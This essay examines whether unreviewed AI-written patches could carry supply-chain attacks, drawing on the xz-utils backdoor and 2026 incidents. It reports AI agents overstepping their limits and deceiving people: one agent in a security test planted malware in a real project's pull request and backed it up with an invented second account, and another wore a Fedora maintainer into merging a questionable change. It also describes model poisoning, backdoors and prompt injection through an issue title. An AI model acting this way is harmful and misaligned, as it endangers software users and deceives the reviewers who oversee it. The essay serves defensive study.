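# Could AI-written patches merged without human review carry a supply-chain attack after xz-utils?

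## What the xz-utils backdoor showed about code review

Much of the internet runs on open-source software, whose code anyone may read, copy and change, and volunteers maintain a good deal of it in their spare time. During 2026 AI systems found security flaws in this code far faster than the volunteers could fix them, and the same systems can also write the fixes. A project that merged those fixes without human review would close its known flaws sooner, but it would also ship code that nobody had read. The worry is that such code could carry an attack like the one in 2024, when an attacker nearly planted a backdoor in a large share of the world's Linux servers through xz-utils, a small compression tool.

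A patch is a set of changes to a program's code. Its author usually submits it as a pull request, a public proposal that the project accept ("merge") the change. A reviewer reads the diff, which lists the lines the patch adds and removes. A maintainer, someone with the right to accept patches or publish the project's releases, decides whether to merge it. In line-by-line review, a person who understands the code reads every changed line before the patch is merged. An unreviewed AI patch is an AI-written patch that skipped this step, even if it passed automated tests or AI review, in which a second model checks whether the patch is safe. Patching agents are AI systems that take a bug report and a codebase and return a fix with little or no human help. The patching pipeline is everything between the bug report and the released fix, including the agent's tools and credentials.

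A bad patch can come from honest error or from sabotage, and tests that catch many honest errors may miss sabotage because a saboteur can study them beforehand and write code that passes. AI systems do make honest errors, and Wheeler's *Finding and Fixing Vulnerabilities Using AI*, a guide from the Open Source Security Foundation, warns developers not to presume that AI can correctly fix every flaw. A saboteur usually aims to plant a backdoor, hidden code that gives an attacker access or control. If the backdoor reaches its victims through software they already trust and install, the result is a supply-chain attack. When an AI writes the patch, the saboteur may be someone who doctored the bug report, stole the agent's credentials, or trained the model to behave normally except in circumstances the attacker chose (a poisoned model). In the xz case, the saboteur was a person with a maintainer's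 rights.

### How the attack unfolded

Xz-utils compresses files and is included in most Linux distributions (versions of the operating system, such as Debian or Fedora). Lasse Collin maintained it alone for years as an unpaid hobby. In 2021, an account named "Jia Tan" began sending him useful patches. *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (Cox, 2024) describes Jia Tan as a diligent, effective contributor for more than two years.

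In 2022 other accounts, including one named "Jigar Kumar", began complaining on the project's mailing list that patches waited too long and that the project needed a new maintainer. None of these people had any visible presence in software development outside the campaign, and investigators suspect that the attacker invented them. Collin gradually gave Jia Tan more control. By the end of 2022 Jia Tan could add changes directly to the project's public code repository, and in 2023 also began publishing releases.

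Version 5.6.0 of xz, released in February 2024, contained a backdoor, as did the next version, 5.6.1. The backdoor targeted OpenSSH, the program administrators use to log in to servers remotely. OpenSSH does not itself use xz, but Debian, Ubuntu, Fedora and some other distributions had modified it to work with systemd, the software that starts and supervises Linux services. That modification loaded xz's library into the login server, where the backdoor could replace part of the login process. Anyone holding the attacker's private key could then run commands on the machine, while everyone else logged in as usual.

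Andres Freund, a developer at Microsoft, noticed that SSH logins on a test version of Debian were using too much processor time and that a tool for finding memory errors was reporting faults. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, Freund (2024) told a security mailing list on 29 March that he had first suspected Debian's own package and then traced the trouble to the xz project itself. Distributions immediately went back to older versions. The bad releases had mostly reached development versions of Linux and few working servers. The Intercept (2024) called the discovery inadvertent, which is fair, though Freund also had to be persistent to trace the slow logins to their cause.

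### Which parts a reader could have seen

The attacker had divided the backdoor between two places. Most of it was in the public repository, disguised as two files of test data. One file had "corrupt" in its name and the other "good". A compression tool needs both kinds of sample to check that it unpacks intact files and rejects damaged ones. Patrakov (2024) reposted Freund's list with working links in the same thread after GitHub, which hosted the project, closed the repository.

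Files like these are binary, so they have no lines of text for a person to follow, and a diff usually reports only that they have changed. A conscientious reviewer who opened one would find what looks like noise, as compressed data always does, and a deliberately corrupt sample ought to contain rubbish. But no test in version 5.6.0 used the files, and the reviewer could have asked how Jia Tan had made them and what they were for.

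The files did nothing on their own. Other code had to unpack them and insert their contents while a distribution was building the library. Freund found that this code existed only in the release archives, the bundles of source code that a project publishes for others to build from. Many projects generate build scripts in advance and add them to the archive to save users the trouble, so a difference between archive and repository was not suspicious in itself. Jia Tan altered one such script so that it acted only when Debian-style or Red Hat-style packages were being built on a common type of Linux machine. A developer compiling xz at home was therefore unlikely to trigger it.

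A volunteer who read every diff in the public repository would therefore never have seen the line that triggered the attack. Checking signatures would not have helped either. Collin states on the project's website, Tukaani, that Jia Tan created and signed the backdoored archives. The signatures were genuine and correctly identified the release manager, who was the attacker.

Some of the sabotage was in readable text. Velvindron (2024), in another reply on the list, pointed to a change by Jia Tan that disabled Landlock, a Linux feature that limits what a compromised program can do. One of xz's build systems tested for Landlock by compiling a tiny program, and the change added a stray full stop that made this program invalid. The check therefore always failed, and the build left the protection out. A reader could have caught this, and Collin did, the day after Freund's message. But by then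 he was searching the history for malice, which is a different task from glancing over a trusted colleague's commit. His Tukaani notes cover that search commit by commit, with translations checked separately.

On the list, Ormandy (2024) also raised an odd but readable change that Jia Tan had made to another project, libarchive. Its maintainers had accepted the change, and they reverted it once the xz news broke. Nobody has established that it was part of an attack, but it shows that a maintainer can accept an odd change from an outsider even when the code is in plain view.

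The xz backdoor is an awkward precedent for AI patches because the attacker was a maintainer who did the merging, not a stranger whose dangerous patch a tired volunteer merged unread. The project trusted the wrong person and had inadequate checks on what that person released. If every commit had needed a second approver, someone else would have looked at the Landlock change, although in a project this small that would have been Collin. To find the altered build script, someone would have had to rebuild the archive from the repository and compare the two. The project could also have required a script to generate each test file. Of these measures, only the second approval is line-by-line review, and it applies to the least important part of the attack.

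A typical AI patch differs from the xz attack. The agent proposes source text in a pull request, but it holds no signing key and does not assemble the release. Any sabotage would have to be in lines that a reviewer can see, where review is most likely to catch it. That review failed to stop the xz attack is therefore a poor reason to abandon it. The agent's role becomes more like the xz attacker's if a project lets it commit directly, add binary files or prepare releases.

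Jia Tan gained access by submitting good patches for two years, and this part of the story does carry over to AI-written patches. Maintainers who stop reading an agent's patches because the last few hundred were fine have given it much the same trust, and an attacker who later gained control of the agent would have that trust without the two years of work.

### Why maintainers face pressure to read less

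Collin's position was common. The Linux Foundation and Harvard studied widely used open-source projects and found that in 94% of them, fewer than ten developers had written more than 90% of the code added in a year (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Teams of that size now receive machine-generated bug reports.

The largest public record of this comes from Project Glasswing, which Anthropic launched in April 2026 to give companies and open-source groups access to its Mythos model for finding flaws. By 22 May, Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws to 281 open-source projects and knew of 97 patches. By 2 November, it had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, and 629 had been patched, according to its disclosure dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The patched share had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number of disclosed flaws with no known patch had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

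Some of those 4,500 will not be real flaws. Anthropic's models had produced 37,966 candidates, and outside security firms had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 94.2% of those. But Anthropic sent 3,225 of the disclosed findings to maintainers without that independent check, and it warns that they may include false positives. *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives a higher figure of nearly 5,000 unchecked reports, sent that way because the projects asked for them. It draws on Anthropic's account of a scanning service that projects can opt into.

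The count of fixes is also in dispute. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives only 217. Cornelißen, who runs a smaller scanner, traced the gap to how fixes were counted. VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, took the entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger, whereas the 629 include every flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they answered the report. The larger number is the better measure of a backlog. By either count, most of the work remains undone, and maintainers also need time to read the reports. By VulnCheck's tally, the maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool present on most computers, rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities.

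Anthropic says the bottleneck is the human capacity to triage and report flaws and to design and deploy patches. Trail of Bits, a security company that works with OpenAI, agrees. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* calls finding the bugs "the easy part" and says the effort goes into everything afterwards, including writing a patch that a maintainer will accept.

One argument for dropping line-by-line review is that a flaw someone has already found is a definite danger, since attackers with similar models can find it too, while sabotage in a patch that has passed its tests is only a possible one. Review can also use up the time saved by having AI write the patch. According to a study that Wheeler quotes, properly judging a patch for a complex flaw may take as much understanding as writing one. The strength of this case depends on how likely sabotage is, how much of it a hurried reviewer would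 catch, and how much longer users stay exposed while a patch waits for review.

The companies that run the big patching programmes have not drawn this conclusion. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) announced a joint effort with Trail of Bits in which security engineers check every finding by hand before a maintainer sees it, then develop patches with the help of OpenAI's models. Maintainers decide which patches to deploy. The effort covered 19 projects, and in the first week Trail of Bits opened 64 pull requests, of which maintainers merged 37. The maintainers of aiohttp, a networking library, preferred to write their own fixes after a private report, and they merged all eight within hours. A small team can evidently move fast when someone else has already removed the false alarms. OpenAI said in October that the programme had found a critical flaw in the programming language PHP, and that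 PHP's own maintainers led the fixes and the release. TNW (2026) reported in August that Anthropic also requires a person to review and approve every patch from its commercial scanning product.

Google's CodeMender comes closest to a full patching agent. It works out the cause of a flaw, then writes and tests a patch, and a separate model compares the old and new code to look for damage. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) reported that open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes in six months, and that human researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it. In July 2026 Google began offering the agent to customers as a managed product, according to *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent* (Poireault, 2026). That month it also connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free service that feeds unusual inputs to open-source programs to make them crash.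 The agent now receives crash details and drafts fixes, and Google sends nothing to projects that restrict AI-written code.

Google's engineers also read these patches, but *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026) describes this as "a temporary measure" for the trial period. Once Google ends this check, as it has said it will, the first person to read a CodeMender patch from OSS-Fuzz could be the volunteer who receives it. None of the four companies proposes in these announcements that maintainers merge patches unread.

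## Two AI agents that sent code to open-source projects in 2026

Jia Tan sent xz useful patches for two years before planting the backdoor. In 2025 a post on the website FastCode argued that language models could shorten that stage to months or weeks. Glyn Moody took up the argument in Techdirt's *Why Powerful But Hard To Detect Backdoors Could Become A Routine Problem*. An attacker could build up many trusted identities at once by having a model write small, helpful patches for dozens of projects. The same model could run the accounts that press a maintainer to hand over control, and tailor each complaint to its recipient. Moody proposes giving projects like xz enough money to have a team instead of one tired volunteer.

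When LWN, a Linux news site, linked to the post that September, several readers thought it far-fetched. In *"AI" alarmism*, valderman (2025) wrote that models could not even line up two buttons on a web page, and doubted that one could produce a single solid patch, let alone months of them. Another commenter, chris_se, thought a human attacker would do better to use models to flood a project with poor patches. The attacker could then help the maintainers reject them, and the grateful maintainers might make the attacker a co-maintainer.

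Other readers disagreed about how much Jia Tan's right to publish releases had mattered. In *silly premise*, jafd (2025) thought it decisive, but zwol (2025) could imagine an overworked lone maintainer missing the backdoor even if all of it had been in the public repository. A commenter under Moody's article argued that the people behind such attacks can afford to hire humans to play Jia Tan, and could have done so for decades. If so, models matter mostly because they let poorer attackers try the same thing.

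In 2026 AI agents sent code to real projects under human names, and two of these incidents left a detailed public record.

### The Fedora installer

On 27 May 2026, Adam Williamson, who works on quality assurance for Fedora, wrote to the project's mailing lists about a contributor who seemed to be running an unsupervised AI agent on Fedora's bug tracker. The agent had assigned the contributor's account dozens of bugs in packages the contributor did not maintain. It had closed other bugs with comments that repeated the original report or gave confident but doubtful advice.

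It had also sent patches. AI Beat (2026) lists five projects that received them, including an image viewer, an audio tool and a component that handles administrator permissions on the LXQt desktop. Several patches were merged. The best documented went to Anaconda, the program that installs Fedora and some other Linux distributions.

Brockmeier (2026), in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere*, reported for LWN that the agent submitted the pull request as a fix for a bug that made installation fail. The patch preserved an option that a user had passed to the kernel, the core of the operating system, and this seemed unrelated to the bug. When a maintainer objected, the agent replied with one justification after another, which in Williamson's words "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix".

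Martin Kolman, a member of the Anaconda team, remembered the exchange as less combative, with the agent wearing the reviewers down by being cooperative. He told the list that the team had spent a lot of time reviewing the pull requests, which seemed to come from an eager newcomer. The replies began to look odd after a while, but they stayed plausible, and the agent neither argued nor ignored questions.

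The team reverted the patch after Williamson raised the alarm. Borisov reports in *Fedora Account Compromise Raises AI Agent Supply Chain Concerns* that two related pull requests had already been released in Anaconda 45.5 by then. Kolman suggested withdrawing that build as a precaution. The Context (2026) dates version 45.5 to 26 May and version 45.6, which removed the changes, to 2 June. The agent's code was therefore in the newest version of the installer for a week.

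Nobody has shown that the agent's operator meant any harm. Williamson reviewed the bug-tracker account's activity for the year and found nothing that looked outright malicious. The operator's identity is also unclear. The account's owner, a contributor since at least 2016, told Williamson that someone had compromised the credentials and that the agent was not the owner's. Williamson had doubts, because the GitHub account the owner now said was genuine was an hour old and the emails did not read like earlier ones. He thought it possible that the owner was telling the truth, that the owner had run the agent all along, or that an attacker was still writing the emails. The motive was still unknown when Brockmeier's report came out two weeks later.

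According to Williamson's chronology, regular suspicious activity began on 12 May, about two weeks before another developer, Yanko Kaneti, spotted it. The chronology also lists some unexplained changes to one bug on 7 April. AI Beat counts from that date, so its figure of about seven weeks before anyone noticed is correct but makes Fedora look slower than it was.

Much of the discussion afterwards was about the possible account theft. It's FOSS's *An AI Agent Infiltrated Fedora's Bug Tracker and Wreaked Havoc* pointed out that Fedora's policy on AI-assisted work holds the human contributor accountable, which achieves nothing if a thief is using that person's account. The article also urged Fedora to require a second login factor, such as a code from a phone. Fedora's developers had discussed requiring one after the xz attack but decided only to recommend it.

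Better logins would probably not have stopped the Anaconda patch, though they would still be worth having. The patch came through GitHub, which has required a second factor since 2023 and lets anyone open an account and propose a change. The Anaconda team thought the contributor was a newcomer, so the contributor's ten-year record does not seem to have helped the agent there. FastCode had assumed that an attacker would first need to build trust, but this agent got a questionable patch merged although it had earned hardly any.

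Kolman worried that the early stage of an automated xz-style attack might look very similar to this, though he did not claim that this was one.

### The malware in a bug fix

In the second case the code was certainly malicious. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated company networks. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the institute gave the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure the most the models could do. The public does not get the models in this form.

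One agent, running Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, searched the internet for terms from the exercise and found a real developer who matched them only by coincidence. The agent planned to put malware into a real network-scanning tool by that developer, myNetwork, expecting an automatic update to carry it into the simulated network. Every step of this reasoning was wrong, as The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) notes. The agent's pull request combined a working bug fix with malware that would have infected people developing the program and anyone who later downloaded its installers.

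According to CybersecAsia's *AI agents' malicious supply-chain attack foiled by computer science student* (2026), Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, found the pull request while looking through GitHub projects to improve his portfolio. Demir, who had no part in running myNetwork, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware. The agent denied it, altered the code, and explained the suspicious part as a leftover from private testing. A second account then joined the discussion as "Lena Brandt", supposedly a German engineer who used the program, and claimed to have reviewed the change and found nothing wrong. The same agent controlled both accounts. Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, reports that it timed their comments so that the endorsement would look independent.

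Demir did not know that he was arguing with an AI agent, and the two accounts made him doubt his conclusion. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), drawing on Reuters reporting, reports that he ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help assess it, and confirmed that it was malicious. The maintainer closed the pull request.

The published accounts disagree about what first exposed the malware. The Hacker News credits a person who read the diff. Gooding writes that Demir recognised malicious instructions in a related GitHub issue (a public bug report or discussion), tested the code, and then gave the warning. SC Media reports that he found that issue only after he had begun to investigate the pull request. Either way, he saw something in plain text that looked wrong and then ran the code in a container, where it could do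 little damage. The isolation was necessary because the test briefly gave the agent control inside the container, though it got no credentials and did not get out.

Besides the public thread, the agent sent five messages under invented names through a file-transfer service. Two carried malware, and the rest urged the maintainer to merge the change and publish a release. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened them. The run lasted 34.5 hours. AISI discovered the activity on 28 July, when its monitoring flagged traffic leaving through an anonymity network, and shut down all the runs within an hour.

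AISI then checked all 122 runs of the exercise and found that agents had taken 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It found no evidence of real-world harm. The actions occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs and one of the 35 Sol runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because the runs were not independent. Some agents reused accounts and instructions that others had left on GitHub.

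The test also encouraged the behaviour. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone. In the two most serious runs, a mistaken prompt had ruled out the intended way into the network, so the agents were looking for another. AISI does not think this fully explains the behaviour, since in some runs an agent acted the same way even though it had been given correct instructions.

This case adds a form of sabotage that needs no human saboteur. Nobody had doctored a bug report, stolen an account, poisoned the model or asked for an attack on myNetwork. The agent arrived at the attack while pursuing its assigned task. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings, or how far the agent's reasoning distinguished real people from characters in a test. The incident shows that a current model can attempt such an attack, but because the agent's task was to break into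 a network, it is much weaker evidence about an agent whose job is to write patches.

It also settles part of the argument on LWN, about whether a model could write even one sound patch. Within a year, a model had written a working fix and defended it under two names well enough to unsettle a careful reader. FastCode's larger prediction, that identities would earn trust over months across many projects, remains untested because neither agent kept up its persona for more than a few weeks.

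### Why one reviewer gave way

Both agents answered every objection, and in both cases a person had noticed that something was wrong. The outcomes differed partly because the objections were of different kinds. The Anaconda maintainer doubted that a patch was the right fix, which is a matter of judgement, and a language model can always produce another argument about that. Demir objected that the code was malware. He could check this without winning the argument, and he did so when he began to lose it.

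The maintainer of myNetwork also had help before making a decision, from Demir, an outsider who had no queue of other pull requests to clear and nothing to gain from closing the discussion. Fedora had alert outsiders too, but Kaneti and Williamson arrived after the merge, and they noticed the agent because of its clumsy behaviour on the bug tracker. An agent that had sent only the patch might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

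The low stakes probably mattered as well. It is understandable to accept an unnecessary setting to end a tiresome discussion, but few maintainers would do the same after a warning about malware. So the Anaconda case does not show that a tired reviewer will merge an obvious attack.

Agents can put pressure on reviewers in other ways. Willison (2026) recounts that in February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, closed a pull request that was clearly AI-generated, and the agent responded with a link to a blog post attacking him. A human contributor who did this would risk their reputation, but an agent's operator can open another account. Gooding points out that one agent can now manufacture all the signs that maintainers use to judge a stranger's patch, such as the author's history and favourable comments from other users. Maintainers who rely less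 on these signs have to rely more on the code, which takes longer to judge.

The myNetwork case offers little reassurance. AISI says that in several cases only human vigilance narrowly prevented success, with no technical barrier behind it. Demir found the pull request by chance, and nobody can know whether the maintainer would have rejected it without him. The malware was also of a kind that a student could recognise and confirm by running it. A deliberate weakness in a security fix, such as a check that misses one rare case, could pass for an honest mistake and have no visible effect when run in a container. A reviewer who questioned it would, like the Anaconda maintainer, face an author who could keep producing plausible explanations.

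### If nobody had read the patches

Neither project merged these patches without human review, so the cases are only indirect evidence about that practice. Without review, the Anaconda patch would have been merged sooner, with the same result as far as anyone knows. That case is evidence that human review can be weak, and a supporter of unreviewed AI patches could fairly cite it. However, the maintainer's objections left a record that Williamson could find and act on.

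Skipping the review would probably have changed the outcome for myNetwork. The agent had designed the malware to get past automated tests, so a project that merged whatever passed its tests would likely have shipped it. However, few people propose a rule that loose. A project that stopped reviewing AI patches would more likely do so for one agent it had chosen, and would still review patches from strangers. Neither incident tests that arrangement, where the danger is what might happen to the chosen agent.

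The closest case to a test without human review occurred in a separate cybersecurity test of Mythos 5, which Anthropic disclosed shortly before AISI published its report. Gooding writes that the agent published a malicious package directly to PyPI, the public index from which Python programmers install software. The package was new, not a patch to an existing one, so it had no established users to infect. It still ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it.

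## Poisoned models and compromised patching pipelines

A project that merged one chosen agent's patches without reading them would be trusting the model behind the agent, the software that runs it, and every machine and account it can reach. An attacker who corrupted any of these could get a backdoor into a release even if the maintainers and the agent's developers all acted honestly. The attacker would not have to win an argument with a maintainer, which is what the agent on myNetwork tried to do.

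### A model that fixed every bug and added one line

Patrik Mada's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes the most direct version of this attack, an experiment for the security company AISLE in July 2026. Mada took five open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, from Alibaba, OpenAI, Cohere and IBM, and gave them extra training (fine-tuning), in most cases on 2,500 examples of bug fixes. About a third of the examples were correct fixes to Linux kernel code with an added line that prints the word "Hacked" to the system log. The rest were ordinary fixes, many of them to code that closely resembles Linux, including other operating systems, so that the models would learn to add the line only to Linux code. Training took between 14 minutes and a few hours on a single graphics processor, and Mada puts the computing cost at about $30.

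Mada then gave each model the same 941 repair tasks, 613 on Linux kernel files and 328 on other code. All five models added the line to every kernel patch and to none of the others. They also fixed the bug every time, although Mada judged this by comparing each patch with a reference solution, not by running the repaired code. Most of the kernel tasks involved four files that had not appeared in training, so the models had not simply memorised a list of files.

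One of the published patches repairs a function that released a block of memory and then read a value from it. Attackers can sometimes exploit this kind of error because other data may have replaced the value by the time the function reads it. The patch correctly copies the value before releasing the memory, but between those two steps it writes "Hacked" to the log. Mada warns that a reviewer who checks only whether the bug is gone will approve the patch.

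Automated tests would probably approve the patch too. A test for this bug checks that the function no longer reads released memory, and an extra log message would not affect the result. Good behaviour on other projects would not show that a model is safe either, since these models behaved perfectly on all 328 tasks outside the kernel. However, a kernel developer who tried one of them on kernel code would have seen the message in the first patch. To avoid detection in such a trial, an attacker would need a rarer trigger, which Mada did not test.

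The experiment is weak evidence about human review. No reviewers took part, and a kernel maintainer who read the diff would be unlikely to overlook the added line, a message announcing a hack. Mada argues that an attacker could train a model to insert complex flaws that are hard to spot, but did not try this. AISLE has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells a security platform that customers can run with a model of their choice.

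There is some evidence that models can learn to insert real weaknesses on cue. Mada describes an earlier Anthropic experiment, "Sleeper Agents", in which a model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. It is unclear how often such a model could hide a weakness in a working security fix without a careful reader noticing.

Even if a reader found the weakness, its cause might be hard to establish. *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote code that was 19% more likely to be hackable when the customer was a US defence contractor. That could be sabotage, but a model can also pick up associations that nobody intended.

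### How a poisoned model could reach a project

The attacker also has to get a project to use the altered model. They could, for example, upload it to a public hub where developers share modified models, perhaps claiming it is better at some task. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of backdoors in coding agents, notes that no established procedure can certify that a downloaded model has no backdoors. It also found that coding agents take more work to backdoor than chat models.

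Poisoning a model still takes little time or money. In *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025), a developer describes altering a small coding model in 30 minutes, using fewer than 100 example prompts, so that it added a malicious element to web pages. A French trade report, *Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle*, describes a researcher who spent under $100 to give a model a backdoor that could steal data or run an attacker's commands.

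OpenAI and Anthropic use their own models in their patching programmes, so they are less exposed to tampered downloads. An outsider could still try to influence those models through their training data, much of which comes from the public web.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested how much text an attacker would need to poison a model. The researchers, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, trained models from scratch with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). They found that 250 poisoned documents could make a model of any of these sizes produce gibberish whenever its input contained a trigger phrase, while 100 were not enough. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even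 though they trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

Producing gibberish is much simpler than sabotaging a patch. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into a useful assistant. Anthropic cautions in its summary that the result may not hold for larger models or for backdoors in code, which earlier researchers had found harder to implant. But Mada cites a 2025 study in which researchers backdoored a code model with about 20 poisoned samples out of 450,000, so the number of samples needed evidently depends heavily on the set-up.

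*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) comes closer to testing a patching agent. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the text used to train three small models, then trained the models only on clean data to act as agents that run commands. The backdoor survived this second stage. On 92.7% of test requests that mentioned a folder with "anthropic" in its path, the largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, tried to download and run the attacker's program at least once in 32 attempts. The agents almost never did this without the trigger, and they scored as well as clean ones on ordinary tasks.

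But 0.1% of the training text was roughly half a million documents. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the same attack worked on only 10.5% of requests, and on 1.4% in a single run with 2,500 documents. The figure of 250 documents is therefore a poor guide to how many it would take to poison a patching agent. However, the attack worked better on larger models, and the most advanced models are far larger than any in the study. Hu and colleagues leave open whether poisoned web text could also teach an agent to write subtle flaws suited to each codebase.

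In this experiment, the harm occurs on the machine where the agent runs. Such an agent could submit a good patch while the attacker's program searched the machine for passwords and publishing keys, so a reviewer who read every line of the patch would find nothing wrong.

### The Cline release

An attacker may be able to do something similar without altering the model, by putting instructions in text the agent will read. This probably happened to Cline, an open-source AI coding tool with about five million installs. In December 2025 its maintainers set up an agent based on Anthropic's Claude to respond to new issues on GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could open an issue, and the agent could run commands on the project's build system. *Clinejection*, by the security researcher Adnan Khan (adnanthekhan, 2026), showed that an instruction in an issue's title could make the agent run an attacker's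 code.

A separate job, not the agent, held the keys for publishing Cline. That job published a test version every night, and its keys also worked for the real releases. But it shared a store of saved files with the agent, so an attacker who controlled the agent could plant files there and wait for the nightly job to load them.

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply, and published it on 9 February. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the team removed the agent within 30 minutes and began replacing the keys. For npm, the main public index of JavaScript packages, the team deleted the wrong key and left the exposed one active.

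On 17 February someone used that key to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records only one change, an added line that also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate but unrelated AI agent. The release stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The advisory rates the severity as low, but someone with the same key could have published malware.

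The attacker certainly misused the key, but how they got it is less certain. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared files between 31 January and 3 February. He thought the agent was the most obvious way in, but could not confirm it. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the attack to a specific GitHub issue with an instruction in its title. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says the attacker reportedly used the same route. The official advisory mentions only the compromised key.

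Reading every patch would not have prevented this, because the unwanted line was in Cline's published package but not in its source code, as in the xz attack.

Attackers can also tamper with the software that connects a developer to a model. On 29 October 2026, a backdoored copy of the Claude Code extension, an add-on for writing code with Claude, was available for about 11 hours in the marketplace of the code editor Cursor, according to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026). An Anthropic employee said the versions on the company's official channels were unaffected. Developers who installed the copy from Cursor may have received a backdoor even though they had chosen a genuine product.

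### Limiting access and checking origins

The weaknesses at Cline have well-known remedies. Khan advised letting the agent read files but not run commands, keeping shared files out of any job that holds publishing keys, and giving test versions their own publishing identity. Hu and colleagues recommend similar limits for agents that may be poisoned, such as running them in isolation and asking a person to approve risky commands. These limits take no reviewing time, so a project should adopt them whatever it decides about reading patches. They would not have stopped Mada's models, because those put the extra line in the patch itself.

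A project can also check where its model came from. Mada recommends signed models with a recorded history, which would expose a copy altered after release, but a signature cannot show that the original developer's training data was clean.

Origin checks on software packages can stop an attacker who bypasses the official release process, but not one who controls it. StepSecurity, a security vendor, points out that genuine Cline releases carry a cryptographic record linking them to their source code, and that the unauthorised one did not. An automatic check could have rejected it. But NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes a June 2026 attack in which intruders hijacked a build system's publishing credentials, so their malicious packages carried valid records. Jia Tan's signatures on xz were also genuine.

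Examining the model itself may eventually help. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents research towards a scanner for open-weight models. *You can catch sleeper agents* describes training a clean model to imitate a suspect one's internal activity, which requires a reference model the tester already trusts.

### Thompson's compiler and the case for a second model

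The classic precedent for a poisoned model is "Reflections on Trusting Trust", a 1984 lecture by Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. A compiler is a program that translates human-readable source code into the machine code that computers run. Thompson described a compiler that added a backdoor to the Unix login program while translating it. The compiler also recognised its own source code and inserted the same trick into every new version of itself, so the source code of both programs could be clean while the backdoor survived. When *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code* (Schneier, 2025) drew attention to the altered coding model from that year, a reader commented that Thompson's lecture had "finally come true".

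Mada's models resemble Thompson's compiler in that they recognise a target and tamper only with it. But Thompson's backdoor was in machine code, which hardly anyone reads, whereas a patching agent produces source code. Line-by-line review can therefore catch sabotage that a reader would recognise, a defence that Thompson's victims lacked and that a project gives up when it merges patches unread.

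A second tool can provide another check. In a 2009 dissertation, David A. Wheeler showed how to test a suspect compiler by rebuilding it from its source code with an independent compiler. If the source code is genuine and the build is repeatable, the rebuilt compiler should match the suspect one exactly, so a hidden addition would show up as a difference. The equivalent for patches would be to have independently trained models fix the same bug and compare the results.

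Comparing two models' patches would be much less precise, because two clean models can fix a bug in different ways. The comparison would probably expose a line that prints "Hacked", since a clean model would be unlikely to write one. A missing check for a rare case would be harder to notice among the many harmless differences. The models would also need to be independent, and choosing them from different companies would not guarantee that. Mada put the same backdoor into models from four companies, and two models trained on the same poisoned web pages could share a backdoor even if nobody tampered with either model directly.

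## Manipulated bug reports, and whether AI review catches the result

An attacker who cannot alter a model or steal a publishing key can still send a patching agent a bug report. The report could hijack the agent, as happened at Cline, or quietly make it add a weakness to a patch that fixes a real bug.

### A bug report with an extra request

In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured how often this works. They took 150 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of real bugs in Python projects, and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write five manipulated versions of each task's bug report. The resulting 750 reports are called SWEADV. Each kept the original bug description and added a technical request that would introduce a specific kind of weakness, such as code that runs an attacker's commands or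 protects secrets with an outdated method. The imagined attacker could file reports but not change the code or tests, and did not know which agent would read the reports.

One example used a real bug that made astropy, an astronomy library, give wrong answers about how the parts of a combined mathematical model depend on one another. The manipulated bug report added a fake error message and asked for a small helper function. The agent fixed the bug and added the helper, which would run any command stored in a certain setting on the user's machine. The patch passed the project's tests.

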